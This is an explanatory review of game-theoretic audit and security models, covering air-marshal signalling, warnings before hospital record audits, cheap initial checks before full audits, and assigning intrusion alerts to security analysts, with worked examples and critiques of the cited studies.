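In the air marshal example, nine marshals protect 20 equally important flights. An attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one. The marshal service loses 2 from an attack on an unguarded flight and gains 1 from an attack on a guarded one. Spreading the marshals evenly guards each flight with probability 0.45, so the attacker expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and attacks. The service's average payoff is then 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 2 = −0.65. A tenth marshal would have prevented the attack by reducing the attacker's expected gain to 0.

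Now suppose the captain can make an announcement after the attacker has boarded. On every guarded flight, the captain announces that a marshal is on board. The captain makes the same announcement on nine in eleven unguarded flights, chosen at random, and says nothing on the rest. Passengers hear the announcement on 90 per cent of flights, and half of those flights have a marshal. An attacker who knows the policy and hears the announcement expects to gain 0 by attacking and, under the usual assumption about ties, gives up. On the other 10 per cent of flights, the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The service's average payoff rises from −0.65 to −0.2, and the attacker's stays at 0.1.

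The service benefits because an attack after the announcement would be worth nothing to the attacker, while the service would lose 0.5 on average. Xu and colleagues prove that optimal signaling never changes the attacker's expected gain. They also prove that signals can help the defender by deterring an otherwise profitable attack when the ratio of the attacker's loss if caught to its gain if not caught is larger than the ratio of the defender's benefit from a catch to its loss from a miss.

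In a zero-sum game the two ratios are equal, so signals don't help the defender. They would therefore not help in Vanderbilt's alert-ordering game, which is zero-sum. If the defender's ratio is larger, as with a decoy target, the defender can use signals to tempt an attacker who would otherwise have stayed away.

The timing of the announcement also matters, because it raises the attacker's estimate of the risk on a flight they have already chosen. Xu, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) that informative signals bring the leader no benefit in an ordinary two-player game, because the leader could do at least as well by committing to the behaviour that the best signal implies. The marshal service can't do that. If it committed to guarding one flight half the time, it would have fewer marshals for the others, and the attacker would choose one of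 those.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Hernández and Neeman (2022) use it in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* to decide how to divide enforcement among several locations. In their model, potential offenders receive messages about enforcement and care only about how much of it they expect.

### When the audit comes after the warning

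When a plane's captain warns passengers about air marshals, the marshal service already knows whether one is on board. A hospital that audits at the end of the day hasn't yet chosen which accesses to audit when the warning appears, so it has no such private knowledge. Its warning is a promise to audit warned accesses at one rate and unwarned accesses at another.

Yan and colleagues model this in *To Warn or Not to Warn* as a signalling audit game. Whenever an access raises an alert, the software decides at random whether to show a message such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Four probabilities, which add up to 1, describe the policy for that alert:

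| | Audit later | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | *p*₁ | *q*₁ |
| **No warning** | *p*₀ | *q*₀ |

The overall audit probability is *p*₁ + *p*₀. Users who see no warning go straight to the record. A warned user who withdraws gets 0, and so does the hospital. If an unaudited violation is worth *R* to the attacker and a caught one *P*, a warned attacker withdraws when

*p*₁*P* + *q*₁*R* ≤ 0.

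This is the deterrence condition from the one-record game, applied only to warned accesses.

Yan and colleagues' first alert type covers employees who share a surname with the patient. The attacker gains 400 from an undetected violation and loses 2,000 if caught. The hospital loses 400 from an undetected violation and gains 100 from catching one. After a warning, the attacker withdraws if the chance of an audit is at least one in six, which is 400/(400 + 2,000).

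Suppose the hospital can audit these alerts with probability 0.1. Without warnings, the attacker expects to gain 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 from a violation and goes ahead. The hospital's expected payoff is 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × 100 = −350. It can instead use all its audits on warned accesses and issue as many warnings as it can while still deterring an attacker who sees one. One audit is enough for six warnings, so the hospital warns 60 per cent of the time (*p*₁ = 0.1, *q*₁ = 0.5). In the remaining 40 per cent of cases the attacker sees no warning, opens the record and gains 400.

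| Policy | Share warned | Audit chance after a warning | Attacker's expected gain | Hospital's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0 | none | 160 | −350 |
| Warn everyone | 100% | 0.10 | 160 | −350 |
| Warn only if an audit is certain | 10% | 1 | 360 | −360 |
| Best mixture | 60% | 0.167 | 160 | −160 |

Warning everyone has no effect because employees learn nothing from the warning. Warning only when an audit is certain, as Vanderbilt does with its pop-ups, is worse here than giving no warnings. A one-in-six chance of an audit would be enough to make a warning work, and employees who see no warning learn that they won't be audited. Vanderbilt avoids this problem on its protected records if it shows the pop-up for every access to them.

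The hospital also shouldn't keep any audits for unwarned accesses. If it moved a tenth of its audits to them, it could support warnings only 54 per cent of the time, and its payoff would drop from −160 to −179. Yan and colleagues prove that under the best policy the hospital never audits unwarned accesses of the attacker's preferred type, provided that penalties are large compared with gains and the hospital doesn't lose too much by warning.

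Under such a policy, the hospital never catches anyone, because it audits only warned accesses and every attacker who sees a warning withdraws. All the violations are among unwarned accesses, so the hospital is more tempted to break its commitment than in the one-record game, where the audits only seemed wasteful. An auditor could catch violations right away by moving audits to unwarned accesses, but staff would eventually learn that warnings no longer led to audits.

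### Keeping track of the budget

The hospital has to set the probabilities for an alert as it arrives, without knowing how many more will come that day. The software estimates the number of remaining alerts of each type from previous days' logs and divides the remaining budget among the types by solving one linear program per type, as in the basic security game. It then sets the four probabilities for that alert.

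After each alert, the algorithm subtracts from the budget the audit probability for that outcome. In the example, a warning uses a sixth of an audit and an access without a warning uses none. Since the probability of a warning is 0.6, the average is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 audits per alert, as intended. The budget is therefore a running count of promised audits, which the hospital carries out at the end of the day.

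This method has a weakness late in the day. If the software predicts from the logs that no more alerts are coming, it may have no budget left for a later one, and an attacker could wait for that moment. Yan and colleagues freeze the estimate of future alerts at an earlier value once it falls below a threshold, so the software spends the remaining budget more slowly.

### The cost of putting off honest staff

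Nearly all alerts come from staff doing their jobs, and some of these staff will withdraw when they see a warning. Yan and colleagues call the resulting loss the usability cost. For each alert type, they calculate it by multiplying the probability of a warning, the chance that an honest user withdraws, the number of alerts still to come that day, and the loss from each abandoned access.

In logs of Vanderbilt's existing warnings, users quit 18.6 per cent of the time. With about 197 surname alerts a day and warnings on 60 per cent of them, around 22 honest users would quit each day. If each lost access lowers the hospital's payoff by 1, the payoff falls from −160 to −182, still much better than −350. It would fall to −350 if each lost access lowered it by about 8.7.

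A hospital should think carefully about this number, which is set relative to the loss of 400 from a missed violation of this alert type. Warnings on surname alerts are not worthwhile at the start of the day if an abandoned access is more than about one forty-sixth as bad as a missed violation. Yan and colleagues try losses of 1, 5 and 10, and note that they know of no perfect measure of this loss for medical records. A doctor who gives up on a record needed for treatment could do a patient serious harm, but some of the 18.6 per cent may have been snoopers, whose withdrawal is a success.

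Yan and colleagues prove that the best policy gives no warnings if warning everyone for the rest of the day would do more harm than a missed violation. The harm from warning everyone shrinks as the day goes on, so a hospital might start warning only in the afternoon.

The hospital could also move its warnings to a rarer alert type, such as alerts for staff in the same department as the patient, which number only about 29 a day. Suppose each lost access reduces the hospital's payoff by 10. If the hospital steers the attacker to these records and warns 60 per cent of the time, its payoff is about −232, compared with −350 without warnings.

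### Which alerts get a warning

Yan and colleagues prove that when there are several alert types, the best policy shows warnings only on the type the attacker is expected to choose. Warned attackers gain nothing on any type, so removing the warnings from the other types can't make those types more attractive, and it makes the system easier to use.

They also prove that warnings don't change the audit probabilities. The best warnings leave the attacker's gain unchanged, so the auditor needs the same audits to hold the attacker to that gain. The proof assumes that the auditor can move audits freely from one type to another. Xu and colleagues show that in security games more generally, the best allocation of guards can change once signals are available.

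The auditor never does worse with the option of warning, because it can always set the warning probability to zero.

These results assume that the attacker breaks ties in the hospital's favour. All seven alert types give the attacker the same expected gain of 160, and the policy assumes that the attacker picks the surname type, which harms the hospital least. But the attacker could just as well open the record of a patient who shares their surname and address, where the hospital loses 2,000 if it misses the violation. With no warnings on that type, the hospital's expected payoff is about −1,750. A cautious hospital could put warnings on all seven types. If each lost access counts as 1, that would add only about 34 to the usability cost and would limit the loss from the violation itself to 400.

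### The test on Vanderbilt's logs

Yan and colleagues tested the policy on logs from 56 working days in 2017, with 10.75 million distinct combinations of date, employee and patient. They used each of the last 15 days as a test day and estimated that day's alerts from the previous 41 days. They used the seven alert types from the earlier study, and people working in the field helped set the payoffs. The baseline recalculated audit probabilities after each alert in the same way but gave no warnings.

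The table shows how much warnings reduced the hospital's expected loss. "Reserve" is the share of the budget set aside to investigate users who quit and then try again.

| Audits per day | Lost access costs 1, reserve 1% | Lost access costs 10, reserve 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

With 50 audits and the lower cost, the hospital's average payoff was about −186 with warnings and −351 without. The surname example gives almost the same numbers, because a budget of about 47 audits is enough to audit those alerts with probability 0.1. Recalculating the probabilities after each alert made little difference by itself, so the gain came from the warnings. The software took 0.06 seconds per alert on a laptop, too short a delay for users to notice.

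The gain from warnings grows with the budget because each audit supports several warnings, but it can't keep growing. At average alert counts and with these payoffs, about 72 audits a day would deter every violation without any warnings, and the 77 per cent figure comes from a budget about two audits short of that number. In the marshal example, too, one more marshal would have solved the problem. Warnings are most valuable to an auditor who is just short of deterrence, so a hospital in that position should first check whether it can find the staff time for the extra audits.

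As in the alert-ordering test, these percentages are calculated for a hypothetical attacker, who here always withdraws when the formula calls for it.

In the version published in 2020, Yan and colleagues also tested different payoffs. With 50 audits, they varied the attacker's penalty on surname alerts from 500 to 3,500, and the advantage of warnings ranged from 68 to 195. Warnings helped at every penalty tested, but the policy seems to use the correct penalty each time, so the test doesn't show what happens if the hospital misestimates the penalty.

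The surname example suggests that misjudging how much employees mind the penalty would do little harm. Suppose the hospital sets the penalty at 2,000 in its calculations, but the employee treats it as only 1,500. Auditing one in six warned accesses is then too few to deter the employee, who ignores the warning and opens the record. The hospital's payoff returns to −350 before usability costs. To allow for this employee, the hospital could warn only 47.5 per cent of the time and audit about 21 per cent of warned accesses, for a payoff of −210 before usability costs.

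### Trying again until no warning appears

An employee who knows the policy knows that an access without a warning is safe, so they can request the record, quit if a warning appears, and try again later. In the example, each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a warning, so the employee needs two and a half attempts on average. The employee then gains 400 for certain instead of an expected 160, and the hospital's payoff is −400, worse than if it had never used warnings.

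Yan and colleagues reply that withdrawing after a warning exposes the employee. The hospital can't punish someone who withdrew, but it has logged the attempt, and a later access to the same record would be evidence. The hospital can keep a small part of the budget for such cases, which they expect to be rare. An employee who tries again on another day would face the audit rate for warned accesses, because the software would remember the earlier warning. They write this rate as *p*₁, but *p*₁ is only 0.1 in the example, which is too low to deter. The chance of an audit after a warning is one in six, which is high enough.

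Whether the reserve is large enough depends on how many honest users quit after a warning and then return. The hospital has to audit at least one in six returning users to make a second attempt worthless. With 50 audits a day, a 1 per cent reserve is half an audit, enough for three returning users, and a 5 per cent reserve is enough for 15. If 22 honest users quit surname alerts each day and more than three return because they need the record, the 1 per cent reserve is too small. The hospital has some slack, though, because the software sets aside a sixth of an audit for every warning, and there is nothing to audit when the user quits. That frees nearly four audits a day in this example.

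A simpler remedy is to decide at random, once for each employee and patient, whether to show a warning, and then show the same screen every time that employee requests that patient's record. This doesn't stop an employee who would accept any of several records, such as those of different relatives, from trying each until one opens without a warning. Xu and colleagues leave open the same problem for an attacker who watches several targets before choosing one. The 2016 result on two-player games suggests that signals lose their value if the attacker can see them before choosing a target.

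Auditing some unwarned accesses would also make retrying less attractive. Vanderbilt has widened its audits to include random checks of other patients' records, according to *VUMC warns employees about inappropriately accessing EHR systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model's optimal policy would omit such checks for the type that carries warnings, but the checks protect a hospital that has misjudged how employees will respond.

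### Different warnings for different employees

The signalling audit game assumes that there is one kind of attacker, with known payoffs, and that the attacker always acts rationally. Yan and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. Their policy also works for several attackers who have the same payoffs and act independently. They suggest a Bayesian version in which the hospital knows only how likely each kind of attacker is.

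Xu, Freeman and colleagues had already worked out much of the theory. In their main example, an established firm wants to keep a start-up out of the market and has one research team to assign to either of two products. The start-up is working on the first product with probability 0.55 and on the second with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. Without signals, the best random assignment keeps the start-up out 55 per cent of the time. If the firm later learns which product the start-up is developing and can then give it a partial hint about the research team, the firm succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. If the firm must rely on the start-up to report its product truthfully, it succeeds 77 per cent of the time.

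The leader gains only if it can send different signals to different types. For example, a railway that wants to deter fare dodgers could make a separate announcement at each station. A hospital could vary its warnings by job, since the log-in shows whether the user is a nurse or a consultant, and their penalties may differ. But it can't see who is about to resign. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) also studies a follower who reports its own type before receiving a signal. The computation is harder in security games, where Xu, Freeman and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for several attacker types is NP-hard, although they identify an easy special case.

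*Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (Chen, Hu and Jiang, 2022) drops the assumption that the auditor can predict the attacker. In its model, the same auditor and attacker meet repeatedly, and the auditor's probabilities of warning and auditing depend on what happened in the previous round. By choosing these probabilities to form a zero-determinant strategy, the auditor can fix the attacker's long-run average payoff whatever the attacker does.

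The approach has been tested only in simulations, and it doesn't suit hospitals well. The model assumes that the attacker gains from an attack even when the auditor catches it, so nothing deters the attacker in a single round. It also needs many rounds against the same attacker, whereas a hospital can dismiss a snooping employee after the first round.

### Warnings to real employees

The best field evidence concerns emails sent after a violation. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom its monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission between January and July 2018. On the night of the access, the center emailed a random 219 of them to say that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that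 unauthorised access violates patients' privacy. The other 225 received no email.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The center later confirmed that all of these accesses were privacy breaches. It disciplined all the offenders, but only after the trial, so the difference must come from what the emailed employees believed would happen next rather than from punishment.

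The trial report has "nonrandomised" in its title, although the text describes random selection. Its description of the statistical test mentions hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from another study. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this is likely to explain the gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but the result comes from one hospital, and the employees were followed for seven months at most.

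The warning in the signalling game comes before a violation and signals a one-in-six chance of an audit, whereas the email went to people the hospital had already caught and gave them proof of detection. The trial therefore supports a broader assumption behind all these models, that employees respond to their perceived chance of being caught. It doesn't show whether a pop-up stops a first violation, or whether employees would learn and trust an audit rate of one in six. Researchers have tested responses to uncertain warnings in laboratory games, but the players weren't risking their jobs.

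The trial also suggests that the repeat-access query tested at Michigan could miss many violations. Of the 326 repeat violations in the group without emails, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, so the query would have cleared nearly all of them.

Pop-ups may also lose their effect if staff see them too often. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45 per cent of users, authorised themselves through an emergency override to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. Staff probably see a screen that appears this often as routine, and nobody could audit that many accesses closely.

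The signalling game has a similar limit, since an employee who sees warnings on more than 60 per cent of surname alerts should ignore them. But employees can work this out only if they know the audit rate. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Medical Center Information Systems Access and Confidentiality* (2023, revised July 2026) tells clinicians that the system logs every keystroke and the hospital routinely runs audits. It gives no rates, so clinicians have to guess how often a warning leads to an audit.

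## Cheap initial checks before a full audit

A hospital can collect information before it spends hours on a full audit. A clerk might need only a few minutes to check whether the employee was on shift and whether the patient had an appointment on that ward. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds an initial check of this kind to the audit game.

The auditor first announces how often it will make an initial check on each target and how likely a full audit is after each possible result. The attacker then picks a target. The auditor makes the initial checks, some of which turn up clues, and carries out full audits with the announced probabilities. The initial checks and the full audits have separate budgets.

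A clue isn't proof, and only a full audit catches the attacker. The true-clue rate is the chance that a check on a target finds a clue if there has been a violation there, and the false-clue rate is the chance that it finds one if there hasn't. The model assumes that the true-clue rate is higher than the false-clue rate on every target.

### What an initial check saves

Suppose an initial check of a record finds a clue with probability 0.6 if an employee has snooped in it and 0.12 if nobody has. The hospital checks the record half the time and audits it only if it finds a clue. An employee who snoops faces a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of an audit. If nobody snoops, the hospital audits the record with probability 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Without initial checks, the hospital would have to audit the record with probability 0.3 each period, whether or not anyone had snooped, to deter snooping equally.

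Half a check therefore saves 0.24 audits, so checks are worthwhile if each uses less than 0.48 times the resources of an audit. That threshold is the true-clue rate minus the false-clue rate, and a check can't save more than that.

In the three-record example, the hospital had half an audit per period but needed 0.65 to steer the employee from the celebrity's record, A, to the neighbour's, C. If the hospital can also check the former spouse's record, B, one period in three, with the same clue rates, half an audit is enough:

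| Record | Initial check | Audit after a clue | Audit without a clue | Audit probability if the employee opens it | Audits used if the employee opens C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a celebrity | never | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B: the former spouse | 1 in 3 | always | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| C: a neighbour | never | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each record is now worth 2 to the employee, who opens C if ties are broken in the hospital's favor. The hospital's payoff rises from −9 to −2.

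In Liu and Shen's model, the attacker always picks a target. If the model also includes a dummy record that represents committing no violation, as in the punishment game, the hospital can deter the employee completely with 0.21 audits and 1.74 initial checks per period. Without initial checks, complete deterrence took 1.04 audits.

### Which simplifications cost something

With 50 records, there are about a quadrillion possible combinations of clues, and a full plan would need an instruction for each. Liu and Shen prove that the auditor loses nothing by deciding whether to audit each record from only two clues, its own and the one on the record the employee is expected to open. They assume that clues on different records are independent, so the remaining clues can't help the auditor tell whether the employee chose this record or the expected one.

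They then let each record's audit depend only on that record's own clue. This restricts the auditor, and they don't measure how much the auditor loses as a result. Suppose twenty records each need an audit probability of 0.25, which takes 5 audits, and the hospital can make one initial check per period. Under the own-clue rule, that check saves at most 0.48 audits. The hospital could instead check the record it expects the employee to open, and audit the other twenty only if it finds no clue there. If the employee does as expected, the check finds no clue only 40 per cent of the time, so the hospital performs 2.27 audits on average and saves 2.73.

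The second plan works badly in a hospital where most periods have no snooping. The check then finds nothing 88 per cent of the time, and the hospital needs all 5 audits. The own-clue rule doesn't have this weakness and is easier to carry out.

Under the own-clue rule, the auditor loses nothing by always auditing after a clue. Clues are more likely after a violation, so moving audits from accesses without clues to accesses with them keeps the threat to the employee the same and reduces the number of audits that find nothing.

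To choose the numbers, Liu and Shen's method takes each record the employee might be steered to and tries a value for the employee's gain. The attack-set formula then gives the audit probability that every record needs, and a program finds the initial checks that achieve those probabilities with the fewest audits. A binary search finds the smallest gain that fits the audit budget.

These programs aren't convex, because initial checks have increasing returns. Liu and Shen describe each program as convex, which would guarantee a quick solution. For a record that needs an audit probability of 0.3, with the clue rates above, checking a quarter of the time saves 0.10 audits and checking half the time saves 0.24. With two such records, checking only one of them half the time is better than checking both a quarter of the time. In a convex problem, a compromise between two equally good plans is never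 worse than either.

The error is in their final reformulation, which requires the product of two variables to equal 1. The convex constraint that standard solvers handle sets only a minimum for such a product, as defined in *Conic quadratic optimization*, a guide from the optimisation software maker MOSEK. Replacing the equality with a minimum doesn't work here, because the objective improves as one of the variables grows, so the solver would increase that variable without limit.

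The best plan therefore checks almost every record either as often as is useful or not at all. Choosing which records to check is a knapsack problem, so the method isn't guaranteed to be fast. Its results may still be correct, because Liu and Shen used the solver Gurobi. According to Gurobi's *Quadratic Constraints*, the solver accepts non-convex constraints by default and finds the best overall solution if it has enough time.

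### Why the expected record gets no check

Liu and Shen also prove that, under the own-clue rule, the auditor has no reason to check the record the employee is expected to open. On that record, the average number of audits equals the employee's chance of being caught, however the auditor chooses when to audit. A 0.3 chance of catching the employee requires 0.3 audits on average, with or without an initial check. Checks save audits only on records the employee leaves alone. For those records, the true-clue rate determines the chance of catching the employee if they opened one, and the false-clue rate determines how many audits the auditor performs.

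So every clue in the model is a false alarm. As with the warnings, the plan works only if the auditor commits to audits in which it expects to find nothing.

*Audit the Auditors* (2026) models how a stakeholder verifies audit reports. The stakeholder either commits to an amount of verification before the auditor starts work or decides later using private information. Liu and Shen's auditor combines the two approaches by announcing in advance how it will respond to later evidence.

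The result about the expected record also depends on the employee snooping in every period. If the employee snoops in one period out of ten, checking the expected record half the time and auditing only after a clue takes 0.084 audits per period, compared with 0.3 without checks. A real hospital would therefore gain from checking that record too.

### What the simulations show

Liu and Shen compared their method with the standard game, in which the auditor makes no initial checks. They averaged the results over 100 games per setting. For each game, they drew rewards, audit costs and true-clue rates at random between 0 and 1, and penalties between −1 and 0.

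The main test had 50 targets, an audit budget of 5 and an investigation budget of 0.1. An initial check cost between a tenth and a half as much as an audit of the same target, and the false-clue rate was between a tenth and a half of the true-clue rate. The auditor's payoff rose substantially when checks were cheap and accurate.

The break-even rule limits the gain. When checks are cheapest and most accurate, spending 0.1 on them can free at most 0.9 of audit budget, equivalent to an 18 per cent increase. When they are most expensive and least accurate, spending 0.1 can free at most 0.1, so the checks at best break even.

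A second test varied the investigation budget from 0.05 to 0.5, with audit budgets of 1 and 3. The auditor's payoff rose with the investigation budget, and small amounts helped considerably when audits were scarce. A third test set the audit budget at 1 and measured how much more audit budget the standard game would need to match the two-stage plan. At every accuracy level tested, this extra audit budget was much larger than the investigation budget spent on the checks.

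Both of these tests set the resources needed for a check at random, from none to as much as a full audit. Among 50 targets, the least demanding check would then need only about a fiftieth of an audit's resources on average, and an auditor with a tiny budget can spend it on such checks. A privacy office whose checks all take ten minutes has no unusually quick ones to choose. Since the payoffs were also random, the simulations can't show how much a particular hospital would gain.

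### Initial checks in accounting

Liu and Shen took the idea from accounting, where auditors do preliminary work before testing individual transactions. *AS 2110*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, requires auditors to assess risks first and design further tests accordingly. They study the company and its controls, question managers and compare the accounts with what they would expect. According to the standard, these comparisons often use preliminary or highly aggregated data, which makes them less precise than detailed tests.

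Wright and Ashton (1989) studied 368 adjustments that one large firm proposed in 186 audits. Three inexpensive procedures had signalled about half of the errors: asking the client, looking for the previous year's errors, and comparing figures. In 58 Norwegian audits studied in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003), the same kinds of procedure detected only 29 per cent of misstatements, while detailed tests detected 62 per cent.

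Neither percentage is a true-clue rate, because both studies count only errors that auditors eventually found. The rates in the game also depend on errors nobody found and on clues that led nowhere. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, warn that detected errors may not be representative of all errors. In experiments with equal numbers of overstated and understated accounts, letters asking customers to confirm what they owed uncovered more of the overstatements. They add that such studies don't separate fraud from honest mistakes, which matters here because an audit game models only deliberate violations.

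In Liu and Shen's game, the auditor does fewer full audits where initial checks find no clue. Loebbecke and Steinbart (1987) simulated a similar practice, where accountants do less detailed testing based on a preliminary review of annual figures, and concluded that the review was probably too unreliable for this in most cases. An unreliable check can still be useful in the game, but only if the auditor knows how unreliable it is.

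### Hidden, planted and linked clues

The clue rates in the model are fixed, but a real attacker can try to change them. In the three-record example, suppose the employee opens the former spouse's record, B, only while on shift, which lowers its true-clue rate from 0.6 to 0.4 without the hospital knowing. The audit probability for B drops from 0.25 to 0.19, and B is now worth 3 to the employee, more than either of the other records. The employee therefore opens B, and the hospital's payoff is −25.5, compared with −9 without any checks. If the hospital had planned for the lower rate, it could have kept the employee choosing C with the same budget of half an audit by checking B 56 per cent of the time.

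Hiding evidence is a particular concern in accounting because the people under suspicion supply much of it. Under the PCAOB standard, audit teams should discuss how managers could conceal fraud and remember that managers are often best placed to commit it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors also tend to start from management's unaudited figures, which may bias their decision about whether to look further.

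An attacker can also plant clues. If the hospital checks a record half the time, a planted clue raises the expected number of audits of that record from 0.06 to 0.5 per period, so ten decoys would use 5 audits instead of 0.6. Under the own-clue rule, decoys don't reduce the announced audit probability for other records, but the staff may not have time to audit at that rate.

Real auditors fall for diversions. In an experiment reported in *Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), auditors were worst at detecting manipulated earnings when the diversion led them to accounts with no errors. They did best when it led them to accounts with other errors, so a decoy that contains a real error can backfire.

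Clues may also be linked without anyone tampering with them. Suppose the hospital checks each of 50 innocent records with probability 0.5, and each check has a 0.12 chance of producing a false clue. The hospital expects 3 audits a day. If false clues are independent, being able to do 7 audits is enough on 99 days out of 100. If one cause, such as a wrongly entered shift rota, produces false clues on all the checked records together, the average is still 3, but the hospital faces about 25 audits on 12 days out of 100 and none on the others. The plan limits only the average number of audits, so it doesn't prevent those 12 days, when the hospital can't audit after every clue.

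The auditor can make hiding and planting harder by relying on clues the attacker can't reach. Wright and Ashton found that when a company's internal controls were weak, evidence from outside its accounting records signalled relatively more of the errors. A hospital might check an access against door-badge records kept by another department rather than ask the employee's own ward.

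## Sharing out intrusion alerts among security analysts

A security operations centre has much the same problem as a hospital's privacy office, but for a whole computer network. Detectors monitor traffic, servers and laptops, and raise an alert when something looks like an intrusion. Junior analysts sort the alerts, more experienced ones investigate the suspicious cases, and others look for intruders the detectors missed. The team is the auditor, and the attacker is anyone trying to break in.

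Few alerts come from real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If such a centre receives 100,000 alerts a day, about ten are linked to real attacks. A filter that keeps 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest still leaves analysts with about 1,000 harmless alerts to read each day.

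According to the same survey, overloaded analysts cope by muting whole classes of alerts or reading only those the software rates as severe. An attacker who guesses this can choose a method that raises low-rated alerts. Analysts can also miss serious alerts among all the others, as staff did in the 2013 attack on the retailer Target.

### Two analysts and fifteen alerts

Schlenker, Xu and colleagues modelled the assignment of alerts to analysts as a Stackelberg game in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017). The security team commits to a random assignment, and the attacker learns the probabilities before choosing what to attack and how.

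Suppose ten network alerts and five malware alerts arrive in a shift. Analyst A can check four alerts of either kind, and Analyst B can check two network alerts but no malware alerts. The attacker gains 1 if nobody checks the alert that the attack raises, and loses 1 if somebody does.

| A clears | Network alerts checked | Malware alerts checked | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 network | 60% | 0% | 1 |
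| 2 network, 2 malware | 40% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 4 malware | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |

Only A can handle malware, but the best plan is for A to check two malware alerts and two network alerts per shift. If A checked only malware alerts, network attacks would have a four-in-five chance of going unseen, and the attacker would switch to those. Stopping the attacks altogether would require checking half the alerts of each kind, or 7.5 per shift, and the team can clear only six.

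Analysts can also differ in skill. If B recognises only half of the attacks among the alerts B checks, A should clear slightly more network alerts, averaging 2.33 network alerts and 1.67 malware alerts per shift. The team then catches a third of the attacks of each kind. To reach these averages, A can clear two alerts of each kind with probability 2/3, and otherwise three network alerts and one malware alert.

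In the full model, the attacker picks a system and an attack method, and each method raises alerts of different severity with known probabilities. In one example, a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, raises a high-severity alert 80 per cent of the time, a medium one 15 per cent and a low one 5 per cent. A team that checks 60 per cent of high alerts, 20 per cent of medium ones and no low ones catches 51 per cent of these attacks. It catches only 6 per cent of attacks by a method with the high and low probabilities swapped.

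### Shifts that don't divide evenly

The example works out neatly because every alert takes a quarter of A's shift or half of B's. Suppose instead that one analyst faces five malware alerts, and each takes 0.4 of a shift. Dividing the time suggests 2.5 alerts per shift, which is half of them and just enough to make an attack worthless. But the analyst can finish only two in a shift, and no mixture of shifts with two alerts or fewer averages 2.5. The real audit probability is 40 per cent, and the attacker gains 0.2. (The model doesn't let analysts carry a half-finished alert into the next shift.)

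Schlenker and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment is NP-hard even for one analyst. The difficulty comes from the differing times, since alerts have to fit into a shift like the hiker's items into the knapsack. The problem is easy if each analyst needs the same time for every type of alert. The team can also carry out any averages exactly if every alert takes a half, a third or another unit fraction of a shift, and there are enough alerts to keep everyone busy.

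For other cases, they replace each analyst's time limit with whole-number quotas. If a server alert takes an analyst a whole shift and a laptop alert takes half of one, the quota is either one server alert or two laptop alerts. In earlier work on random allocation, Budish and colleagues showed that a lottery over real assignments can produce any averages that respect such quotas.

The program then searches for the best quotas one analyst at a time. It drops any combination that couldn't beat the best plan found so far, even if the whole-number problem is ignored for the remaining analysts. A faster version tries only quotas close to the averages from simple division. The program can also mix several sets of quotas, so that an analyst handles server alerts on some shifts and laptop alerts on others.

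The tests used random games in which the team lost between 1 and 10 from an undetected attack and nothing from a detected one. With five analysts, the faster search was up to 100 times quicker than the full search and reduced the payoff by less than 1 per cent. With 100 systems and ten analysts, the faster search took about 40 seconds.

With 20 systems, ten analysts and four types of alert, the game's schedule gave the team an average payoff of −7.52. The average was −9.09 when analysts started with the most severe alerts from the most critical systems, and −9.65 when alerts were assigned at random. The game's schedule cut the loss by about 17 per cent compared with the priority list. The loss was still heavy, since the worst possible payoff was −10, which suggests that ten analysts were far too few.

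These tests also can't show deterrence, because a caught attacker loses nothing and so has no reason to hold back. The setting came from the US Air Force, where automatic screening reduces millions of daily alerts to thousands, but the payoffs were random numbers. Schlenker and colleagues note that it doesn't matter whether the team moves first, because the game is zero-sum.

### More attackers and uncertain numbers of alerts

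The 2017 model assumes that there is one attacker and that both sides know the usual number of alerts in each category from past averages. Both simplifications can lead a team to the wrong schedule.

Suppose there are 5 network alerts on half of the shifts and 15 on the others, so the average is still ten. The two-and-two split now checks 80 per cent of network alerts on quiet shifts and 27 per cent on busy ones, or 53 per cent on average. It still checks 40 per cent of malware alerts, so the attacker uses malware and gains 0.2. If A instead clears 1.6 network and 2.4 malware alerts on average, both rates are 48 per cent and the attacker gains only 0.04. A team that planned for exactly ten network alerts on every shift would miss this improvement.

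Now suppose the counts are fixed again, but there are two attackers, one who can only use malware and one who can only attack the network. With the two-and-two split, each gains 0.2. If A clears 2.5 malware and 1.5 network alerts on average, the malware attacker gains nothing and the network attacker gains 0.3, so their total gain falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

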